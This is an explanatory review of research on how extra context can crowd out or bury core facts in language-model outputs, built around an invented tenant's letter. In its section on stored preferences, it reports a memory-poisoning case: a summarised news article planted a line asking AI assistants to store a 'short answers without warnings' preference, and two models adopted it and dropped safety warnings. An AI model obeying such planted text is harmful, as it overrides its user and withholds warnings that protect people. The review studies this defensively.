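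A person checked the results for 50 examples and found the simplest method's lists fully correct in 88% of cases, against 66% for the question method and 48% for the entailment method. Dejl and colleagues think the entailment method failed because it compared statements without their surrounding text. However, the simplest method's performance varied more with the choice of judge model, and in some long texts the judge failed to match a fact with a paraphrase of it.

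The methods also gave different scores to the same answers. When gpt-oss-120b answered 500 questions from Reddit using three web pages for each, its coverage was 83% by the simple method and 71% by the question method. The question method probably gave lower scores because it split the pages into more facts. Coverage figures, like claim rates, are comparable only if the same method produced them.

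Two of the methods remove facts that a model considers irrelevant to the question, but all three give the remaining facts equal weight. With a suitable cut-off, those two might exclude the lift, but they would still give the rent as much weight as the baby. For a text based on notes, it is simplest to list the core facts in advance and ask a checker about each one.

### Coverage, share and prominence

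Core coverage is the share of core facts that the output states correctly. It is 3 of 3 in the tenant's first letter but 2 of 3 in the fuller one, which doesn't mention the baby. A text can have full core coverage and still make its main points easy to miss, so emphasis needs separate measures.

Core share is the percentage of the output's claims that are about core facts. It is 60% in the first letter (6 of 10 claims) and 20% in the fuller letter (4 of 20). The four core claims in the fuller letter are that the heating is off, that it has been off since 3 November, that the tenant wants a repair, and that the tenant wants it by 14 November.

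Prominence is how noticeable the core facts are, which depends on where they appear, how much space they get and whether the text repeats them. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, have a method for measuring space. They count the words that express each point. If a phrase expresses several points at once, each gets an equal part of its words. The total for a point $a$ is $S(a)$, and its share of a response with $W$ words is

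$$\lambda(a) = \frac{S(a)}{W}$$

A rough count for the two letters, which includes the small words in each core statement, gives the following:

| | Letter from the short context | Fuller letter from the long context |
|---|---|---|
| Core coverage | 3 of 3 = 100% | 2 of 3 = 67% |
| Core share | 6 of 10 = 60% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| Words spent on core facts | 21 of 31 = 68% | 14 of 85 = 16% |
| Words before the first core fact | 0 | 71 |

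A landlord reading the fuller letter reads about the rent, the radiators and the caretaker before learning that anything is wrong. If the model mentioned the baby in a final sentence, core coverage would return to 100%, but the 71 words at the start would remain. Mentioning the deadline a second time makes it more prominent but should not change coverage.

Keeping the measures separate is useful because they can give different results, which a single emphasis score would hide. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked eight models about 28 contested topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. A professional debater had written the main arguments for each side. The researchers measured which arguments appeared, how much space each received, which came first, and whether the model asserted an argument or raised it only to dismiss it. All eight models leaned libertarian on social questions and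 left on economic ones. The social lean was stronger in which arguments the models kept in short answers, while the economic lean was stronger in how much space the arguments received.

### What a model keeps when space is short

A word limit forces a model to choose. Trienes and colleagues had 13 models summarise documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They drew up questions that summaries in each field usually answer, such as what condition a clinical trial treated, then answered the questions from the full document and split the answers into claims. For a question $t$ with answer claims $A_t$, the score of a summary $s$ is

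$$f(t,s) = \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a \in A_t}\mathbb{1}[s \text{ entails } a]$$

A content salience map is a table of these scores, with a row for each question and a column for each summary length. The model treats the questions that a 10-word summary can still answer as the most important.

Even the shortest summaries of clinical trial abstracts included the trial's focus and the condition treated, but statistical significance mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. All three physicians in the study rated significant statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance. One model rated them 4 when asked directly, but its summaries implied a rating of only 2.5.

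That mismatch was typical. Models were very consistent in what they kept from one run to the next, but the average correlation between their choices and their own ratings was only 0.33. A model's summaries are therefore a better guide to what it will keep than the priorities it states. The summaries also correlated weakly with human ratings, at most 0.35 for any model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

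Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used the same technique on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, with limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 words. They called an argument core if a model asserted it in at least half of its runs at every length. Only 13% to 22% of the arguments were core, depending on the model, and 26% to 35% never appeared. Core arguments are the ones a model reliably keeps, which may not be the ones a user needs. Models whose answers varied more between runs also had fewer core arguments, so the figure partly measures consistency.

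To apply this method to the tenant's notes, the evaluator asks the model for several letters at each of three lengths (20, 40 and 80 words), all from the same fifteen facts, and records which facts appear. If the rent appears at 40 words but the baby only at 80, the model is ranking a peripheral fact, the rent, above a core one, the baby. This would be a warning even if the usual, longer letter included every fact.

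### Longer texts with a lower core share

A lower core share can be harmless, since a longer text has room for more detail, which reduces the share of every point already there. In the responses that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan collected, the average share of words per argument fell from 12–20% at a 50-word limit to 4–6% at a 1,000-word limit, but every model covered more of the arguments at the higher limit.

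The same can happen in a letter. Suppose the model had opened with the first letter's six core claims and then added the 16 peripheral claims from the fuller letter. The core share would be 6 of 22, or 27%, so core share alone would barely distinguish this letter from the fuller one, which scores 20% and leaves out the baby. Yet this letter would mention the baby and put the problem first, and the landlord could stop reading after three sentences without missing anything important.

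A fall in core share is therefore a reason to check the number of core claims, which shows whether the text lost core facts or only gained detail. In the tenant's example, the number fell from six to four. If the number is unchanged, the position of the core facts shows whether the extra detail comes before or after them. An evaluator can also set the same word limit for short and long contexts. Extra peripheral detail then has to replace other content, so a lower core share is harder to dismiss as harmless.

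How much burying a fact matters also depends on the reader. A lawyer may read every line of a long report, while a landlord with forty flats may read only the first sentence. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured emphasis in the text and left its effect on readers to later work. A simple test would be to show letting agents one of the letters for ten seconds, then ask them what the tenant wants and why it is urgent.

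## When added context weakens the main points

In the invented letters to the landlord, longer notes raise the claim support rate but lower core coverage and core share. Real models would show a similar pattern if adding material around the same core facts raised the share of their claims that the context supports, but led them to omit those facts more often or emphasize them less.

No published experiment appears to have shown both changes at once, so the evidence for this kind of dilution comes from separate experiments. Some counted missing information, while others scored only the overall quality or accuracy of the answer, which can fall for many reasons.

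### Experiments that measured support and coverage together

In the nearest result, from *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), models left out far more of a long clinical note when they rewrote it whole than when they rewrote it in chunks. For notes of more than 2,000 words, precision was 90% and recall 31% when the model rewrote the whole note at once, compared with 87% and 79% in chunks. Precision here is close to a claim support rate, and recall to a fact support rate.

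Much of the gap comes from output length, since the chunked versions contained about three times as many facts. In a second set of results from the same paper, recall differs in the same direction, but by only 6 points. The evaluation also weighted all facts equally, so it doesn't show whether the missing ones were important.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) found the opposite pattern with a 4-billion-parameter model. Raising the text from each retrieved source from 400 to 1,500 characters increased faithfulness from 0.446 to 0.581 and coverage by 0.043, and the model made more claims. But a longer excerpt can contain important facts that a shorter one cuts off. Both sets of notes include the tenant's three core facts, so extra material can't improve their coverage in that way.

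A text can be well supported and still leave out the main points. *LOOMSUM* (2026) describes summaries that made only supported statements but omitted the four claims about foreign exchange that the reference summary emphasised. This is a single case, and it doesn't show that a longer source caused the omission.

### Stored preferences and missing warnings

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, November 2026) directly counts the information missing from answers. Its benchmark has 100 everyday decisions. In each, an assistant remembers a few facts about the user, who then asks a question without mentioning the risk those facts create. For example, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator out of the rain. The answer key lists two or three critical items, such as a warning about carbon monoxide, and some optional ones. An item counts as missing only if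 two judge models both mark it absent.

The table gives the share of answers that missed at least one critical item:

| Model | Relevant facts only | Plus three irrelevant lines | Plus "Prefers short, simple answers" | Plus a planted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 28% | 64% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 6% | 23% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 14% | 27% | 34% |
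| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 7% | 12% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 5% | 14% | 3% |

For the last column, the model had earlier summarised a news article containing a line that asked AI assistants to remember that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's own preference every time. Gemini's whole answer about the generator was then "Under an eave or awning." A checker that looks only for unsupported claims would flag little in that answer.

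Most of the omission in these results comes from shorter answers rather than dilution. A preference for short answers is an instruction, and the models followed it. Gemini's median answer fell from 482 words to 38 when the memory contained that one line. Across all five models, answers written with a stored preference or a note about the user's anxiety missed a critical item 14 points more often than other answers, but only 3 points more often than other answers of the same length. The models would also have had to supply the missing warnings from parametric knowledge, not from the context, so the missing rate doesn't strictly measure core coverage.

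In a condition closer to dilution, Cahyono added 18 ordinary dated entries to the memory, none of them a preference, and Gemini's missing rate rose from 16% to 40%. Cahyono reports this increase only for Gemini, so it may be a weakness of one small model from 2025.

The same experiment is evidence against a general dilution effect. The brevity preference affected DeepSeek and GLM at least as strongly when Cahyono placed it among the 18 entries as when it appeared alone. A single line can keep its influence in a long context, at least when it is about how the model should write.

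### Full papers and selected paragraphs

Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, tested whether models do better with a whole paper or with a few paragraphs from it. They used 2,257 papers from the social and behavioural sciences, with an average length of about 18,000 tokens. Given a finding from the abstract, a model had to locate the matching hypothesis in the body of the paper and then the statistical result that bears on it. These are average F1 scores for Llama 3.2, gpt-oss, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

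| Text supplied | Hypothesis | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 5 paragraphs, standard search | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 20 paragraphs, standard search | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 5 paragraphs, best search | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| The correct paragraph | 0.73 | 0.52 |

For hypotheses, the models did worse with the full paper than with any of the selections, mostly because their precision was lower. Compared with the full paper, the best five paragraphs raised precision by 16 points on average and recall by 6. With the full paper, the models more often returned sentences that were on topic but weren't the hypothesis.

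The results for statistics are less favourable to short contexts. Providing five paragraphs from the standard search worked less well than providing the full paper, probably because the search often missed the right paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at finding statistics when given the full paper than when given any selection from it.

### Relevant facts among distractors

A cleaner test for dilution keeps the important material fixed and adds other text around it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) did this by holding the number of harmful sentences fixed while adding harmless ones. Llama 3 extracted fewer of the harmful sentences as the harmless text grew. However, the prompt told the model what to look for, whereas writing a letter requires deciding what matters.

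Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026), in *UTILMEM*, used open-ended tasks, such as writing a plan or summary from a user's earlier conversations. In one experiment, they supplied every conversation the task needed, added up to 40 others, and shuffled them all. Related distractors shared vocabulary with the needed conversations but didn't help with the task, while unrelated ones came from other subjects. Two judge models scored each answer against a reference answer written from the needed conversations alone, which counted as 100:

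| Model | 10 unrelated conversations | 10 related conversations | 40 related conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 67 | 48 | 47 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70 | 59 | 56 |
| Qwen3-Max | 71 | 63 | 57 |

Most of the loss came from the first few distractors. Two related conversations lowered the score by about a quarter, and those after the tenth made little difference.

The starting score of 100 exaggerates this early drop because the researchers got it by having a judge lightly reword the reference answer instead of having the model write a new one. Any new answer would differ somewhat from the reference, even without distractors. This doesn't affect the comparison between related and unrelated conversations, which is the more informative result. The score also combines missing content with errors, inventions and unsupported inferences, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in quality came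 from omissions.

*ObGynLongBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring core coverage. It tested models on clinical decisions based on patients' records and compared their explanations with the evidence that supported the right decision. Six models used less of this evidence when the records were longer, and their accuracy fell. But patients with longer records may simply have more complicated conditions.

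In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) inserted copied passages, boilerplate or AI-written summaries of the earlier notes into records from 300 hospital admissions, matching the length and position of each insertion. A Gemma 4 model then summarised the hospital stay. Length alone did little harm, as copied passages and boilerplate barely changed the result even when they made up half of the record. At that same proportion, inserting AI-written summaries lowered judged accuracy by 0.43 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale compared with boilerplate or random copied passages.

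Copied notes that an AI had reworded did no harm, so the wording wasn't responsible. An inserted summary may give extra weight to whatever its writer selected. The effect was only about half as large as the ordinary variation between two runs. Claim support also fell, so this was a loss of quality rather than a case of support rising while important facts disappear.

### Compressed financial reports

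A summary can keep the main figures and lose the facts that explain them. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini compress 297 earnings call transcripts and the management commentary from 300 quarterly filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged whether the text supported a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company.

Compression changed the judgement for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls. Rereading the original changed it for 7.0% and 5.7%, so compression caused most of the changes.

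The researchers split the sources into atomic facts to see what the summaries had lost. Headline facts carried the main signal about the company, and context facts qualified it with caveats, comparisons or expectations. The rest were boilerplate. Context facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. For example, a summary might report a rise in revenue without mentioning the one-off sale that caused it.

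Adding back the missing context facts restored the original judgement in 37% of the filings where it had changed. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in 16% to 19%. Some of the reversals seen with context facts would have happened with any extra text, but context facts clearly helped more.

This is omission, even though the summaries mostly kept the headline facts, because a qualifier is a core fact if leaving it out leads the reader to the wrong decision. The experiment didn't add source material, so it doesn't show that doing so caused the loss. Source length may have contributed, since the earnings calls were shorter than the filings and their summaries kept most of the context facts within the same limit on bullet points.

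### Four explanations

Added facts may push out core facts because the output has limited room. The financial summaries fit this explanation, as does the small effect that remained in Cahyono's experiment after adjusting for answer length. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of weaker emphasis. It measured how much each document contributed to an answer as the number of documents $n$ grew, and found an elasticity of −0.68, which means roughly

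$$\text{contribution per document} \propto n^{-0.68}$$

Doubling the number of documents cuts each one's contribution by about 38%. The paper attributes this to a limit on the model's attention, but some decline is unavoidable in an answer of limited length. If the documents shared a fixed amount of influence equally, doubling their number would cut each contribution by 50%. The 38% figure is also an average over documents, so it doesn't show whether the important ones lose as much as the rest.

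A model may also fail to find a core fact in a long input. According to *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), most of the accuracy lost as inputs get longer is due to statements that compete with the right answer. But length alone also lowers accuracy. The paper cites an experiment that hid all the distracting text from the model's attention but kept the needed text in its original position. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens.

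Even a few rivals can have a large effect. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), the context contained 100 distracting documents. Making 10% of them hard, meaning relevant to the topic but misleading, cut the model's attention to the needed document by 76%. In the tenant's notes, the neighbour's working heating, unlike the repainted hallway, could be a rival to the tenant's broken heating. But a current model should easily find the mention of a baby among fifteen short facts, so difficulty finding facts is a more plausible explanation for a hospital record than for this letter.

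Added text could cause the same loss by pushing core facts into a part of the context that the model uses less. The models that Tao and colleagues tested in 2024 drew mostly on the first half of longer contexts. Position probably doesn't explain the *UTILMEM* results, because Qing and colleagues shuffled the conversations.

Finally, a model may take a fact's appearance in the context as a sign that it belongs in the output. If a tenant mentions the rent, the radiators and the hallway, the model may infer that the tenant wants all three in the letter. Including them would weaken the core facts even if the model found those facts easily and had plenty of room for them. None of the experiments above isolates this explanation.

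Psychologists have studied a similar tendency in people, the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details can weaken the influence of relevant evidence on a judgement. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the effect depended on conversational context. People normally expect a speaker to mention only what is relevant, so they may give weight to a detail just because someone mentioned it. In the paper's own experiment, participants estimated how likely each of two suspects was to be the thief. Clues that favoured neither suspect moved their estimates by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 5 points when participants were told there was no new information. After these clues, participants often returned to exactly 50%. The effect isn't universal. In a 2004 study with urns and coloured balls, people largely ignored neutral evidence. The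 comparison with language models is also loose, because these participants revised a probability, while a model writing a letter chooses what to include.

### A test to separate the explanations

An evaluator could separate these explanations by preparing three versions of the notes for each of 200 tenants. The first has only the core facts, the second adds relevant but peripheral facts, and the third instead adds the same number of words of irrelevant text, such as a description of a park. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* padded legal questions with scenic descriptions and suggested, without testing it, that relevant but immaterial facts would do more harm.

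The two longer kinds of notes each need three versions, with the core facts at the start, in the middle or at the end. From each version, the model writes one letter of exactly 60 words and one of any length. That makes seven versions and fourteen letters per tenant. The prompts are otherwise identical.

Setting the answer length in advance is better than adjusting for it afterwards, because the added text may change how much the model writes. Length also affects support scores. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), each additional 100 tokens in an answer lowered its faithfulness score by 0.126 on average.

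The evaluator has to check for omissions separately. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a judge in production use that was prompted not to count information missing from a clinical note as an error.

It also helps to ask the model about each core fact in a separate request with the same notes, for example "Who lives in the flat?" If the model answers correctly but left the baby out of the letter, it could find the fact and didn't select it. The four explanations make different predictions:

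| Explanation | Which added text does harm | Without a word limit | With the core facts first | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited room | Mainly relevant facts | Omissions mostly disappear | Little change | Right answers |
| Difficulty finding facts | Both kinds, especially text with rival statements | Omissions remain | Little change | More wrong answers |
| Position | Both kinds, if they come before the core facts | Omissions remain | Omissions mostly disappear | May depend on position |
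| Inferred importance | Mainly relevant facts | Core facts get less prominence | Little change | Right answers |

Limited room and inferred importance are the hardest explanations to tell apart, and both could apply, since an extra fact competes for space only if the model treats it as worth including. In the letters without a word limit, the number and position of the core claims are better guides than core share. It would also help to add a condition where the prompt explains that an app attached the whole tenancy file automatically, so the extra facts no longer suggest what the tenant wants to say. If the core facts then become more prominent, the model had probably been treating the presence of the other facts as a sign that they were important.

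The comparison should be within tenants. If $c_i(x)$ is the core coverage of tenant $i$'s letter in condition $x$, the loss from added text $a$ is

$$D(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[c_i(\text{core facts only}) - c_i(a)\big]$$

Both letters in a pair must follow the same length rule. The difference between $D(\text{relevant})$ and $D(\text{irrelevant})$ measures how much harm relevant facts cause beyond the harm from length.

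The same method works for a single fact. Suppose that, for 24 of 200 tenants, the letter written from the core facts mentions a baby but the letter written from the longer notes does not, and that the reverse is true for 4. The loss is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 15. Comparing two such losses would require more tenants.

The full finding requires the claim support rate to rise in the same pairs of letters where core coverage falls. As with the Wikipedia topics, scoring the letter written from the core facts alone against the longer notes would show how much of that rise comes from the notes themselves.

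### Remedies

Supplying less material helps if the selection is good. In tests by Koneru and colleagues, a good search helped with both tasks, but a poor one made statistics harder to find. Adding more passages often helps little. *Tool-Schema Compression Enables Agentic RAG Under Constrained Context Budgets* (2026) made room for 17 to 19 more passages in the prompts of 14 models, and 10 of the models showed no gain in F1.

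Selecting original passages also seems safer than storing a condensed version. In the main *UTILMEM* test, a plain search over the original conversations scored about 59 out of 100, while Mem0, a system that stores extracted facts, scored 17. However, Qing and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark favours questions that depend on detail. The simplest way for the tenant to select is to leave the hallway and the rent out of the notes, but a tenant who doesn't realise that the baby matters could leave that out too.

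Marking the core facts avoids this risk if the user marks the right ones, because the user doesn't have to remove anything from the context. None of the experiments described here tested marking. Cahyono's results suggest it could work, since one line about the user's preferences kept its effect among 18 other entries in most of the models it affected. A line such as "The letter must mention the baby" might also keep its effect, but an instruction about content could behave differently from one about style.

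Asking a model to balance its use of the context could make dilution worse. One prompt that Tao and colleagues used for this purpose included the sentence "Ensure that no single context dominates your answer." That may suit an encyclopaedia article, but a letter to a landlord about broken heating should give the heating the most weight.

Asking for the main points first has better evidence. Cahyono tested this with a memory that described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and a user who asked for a simple reply. One remedy was a single instruction never to leave out information that could change the user's decision, and to say when the answer omitted details. The other used two steps. The model first listed one to three points the user had to know, without seeing the description of the user, and then wrote a simple answer that had to include them. The table shows the share of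 answers that missed a critical item:

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Main points first | Ordinary question and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% | 7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% | 4% |

The instruction mainly made models add a statement that they had left something out. Listing the points first restored more of the content than the instruction did for every model except Haiku, for which the two remedies worked about equally well. However, no model returned to its ordinary rate.

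This success may not carry over fully to long notes. In Cahyono's first step, the model didn't see the text that caused the omissions. A model listing the main points of the tenant's notes would still have to read all fifteen facts, and might overlook the baby at that stage. But the tenant can check a list of three points more easily than a letter, and add anything missing before the model writes the letter.

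A system that has to compress its sources can tell the compressor to keep the qualifiers. When Lee, Lee and colleagues asked for the comparison, caveat or offsetting signal needed to interpret each point, the share of filings with a changed judgement fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, with summaries of almost the same length. For earnings calls, which had lost less context to begin with, the share fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%. The researchers also had an agent check several compressed versions against the source and choose one, which lowered the shares to 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls. Even with this check, compression changed the judgement almost three times as often as rereading did for filings, and more than three times as often for calls.

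Restoring missing facts can introduce new errors. In *LongSumEval* (2026), revising every summary of a long document improved coverage but made the summaries less consistent with their sources. Revising only the summaries with low consistency improved both. Rewriting the clinical notes in chunks also reduced precision, but by less. So after adding a mention of the baby to the letter, the evaluator should check the letter against the notes again.
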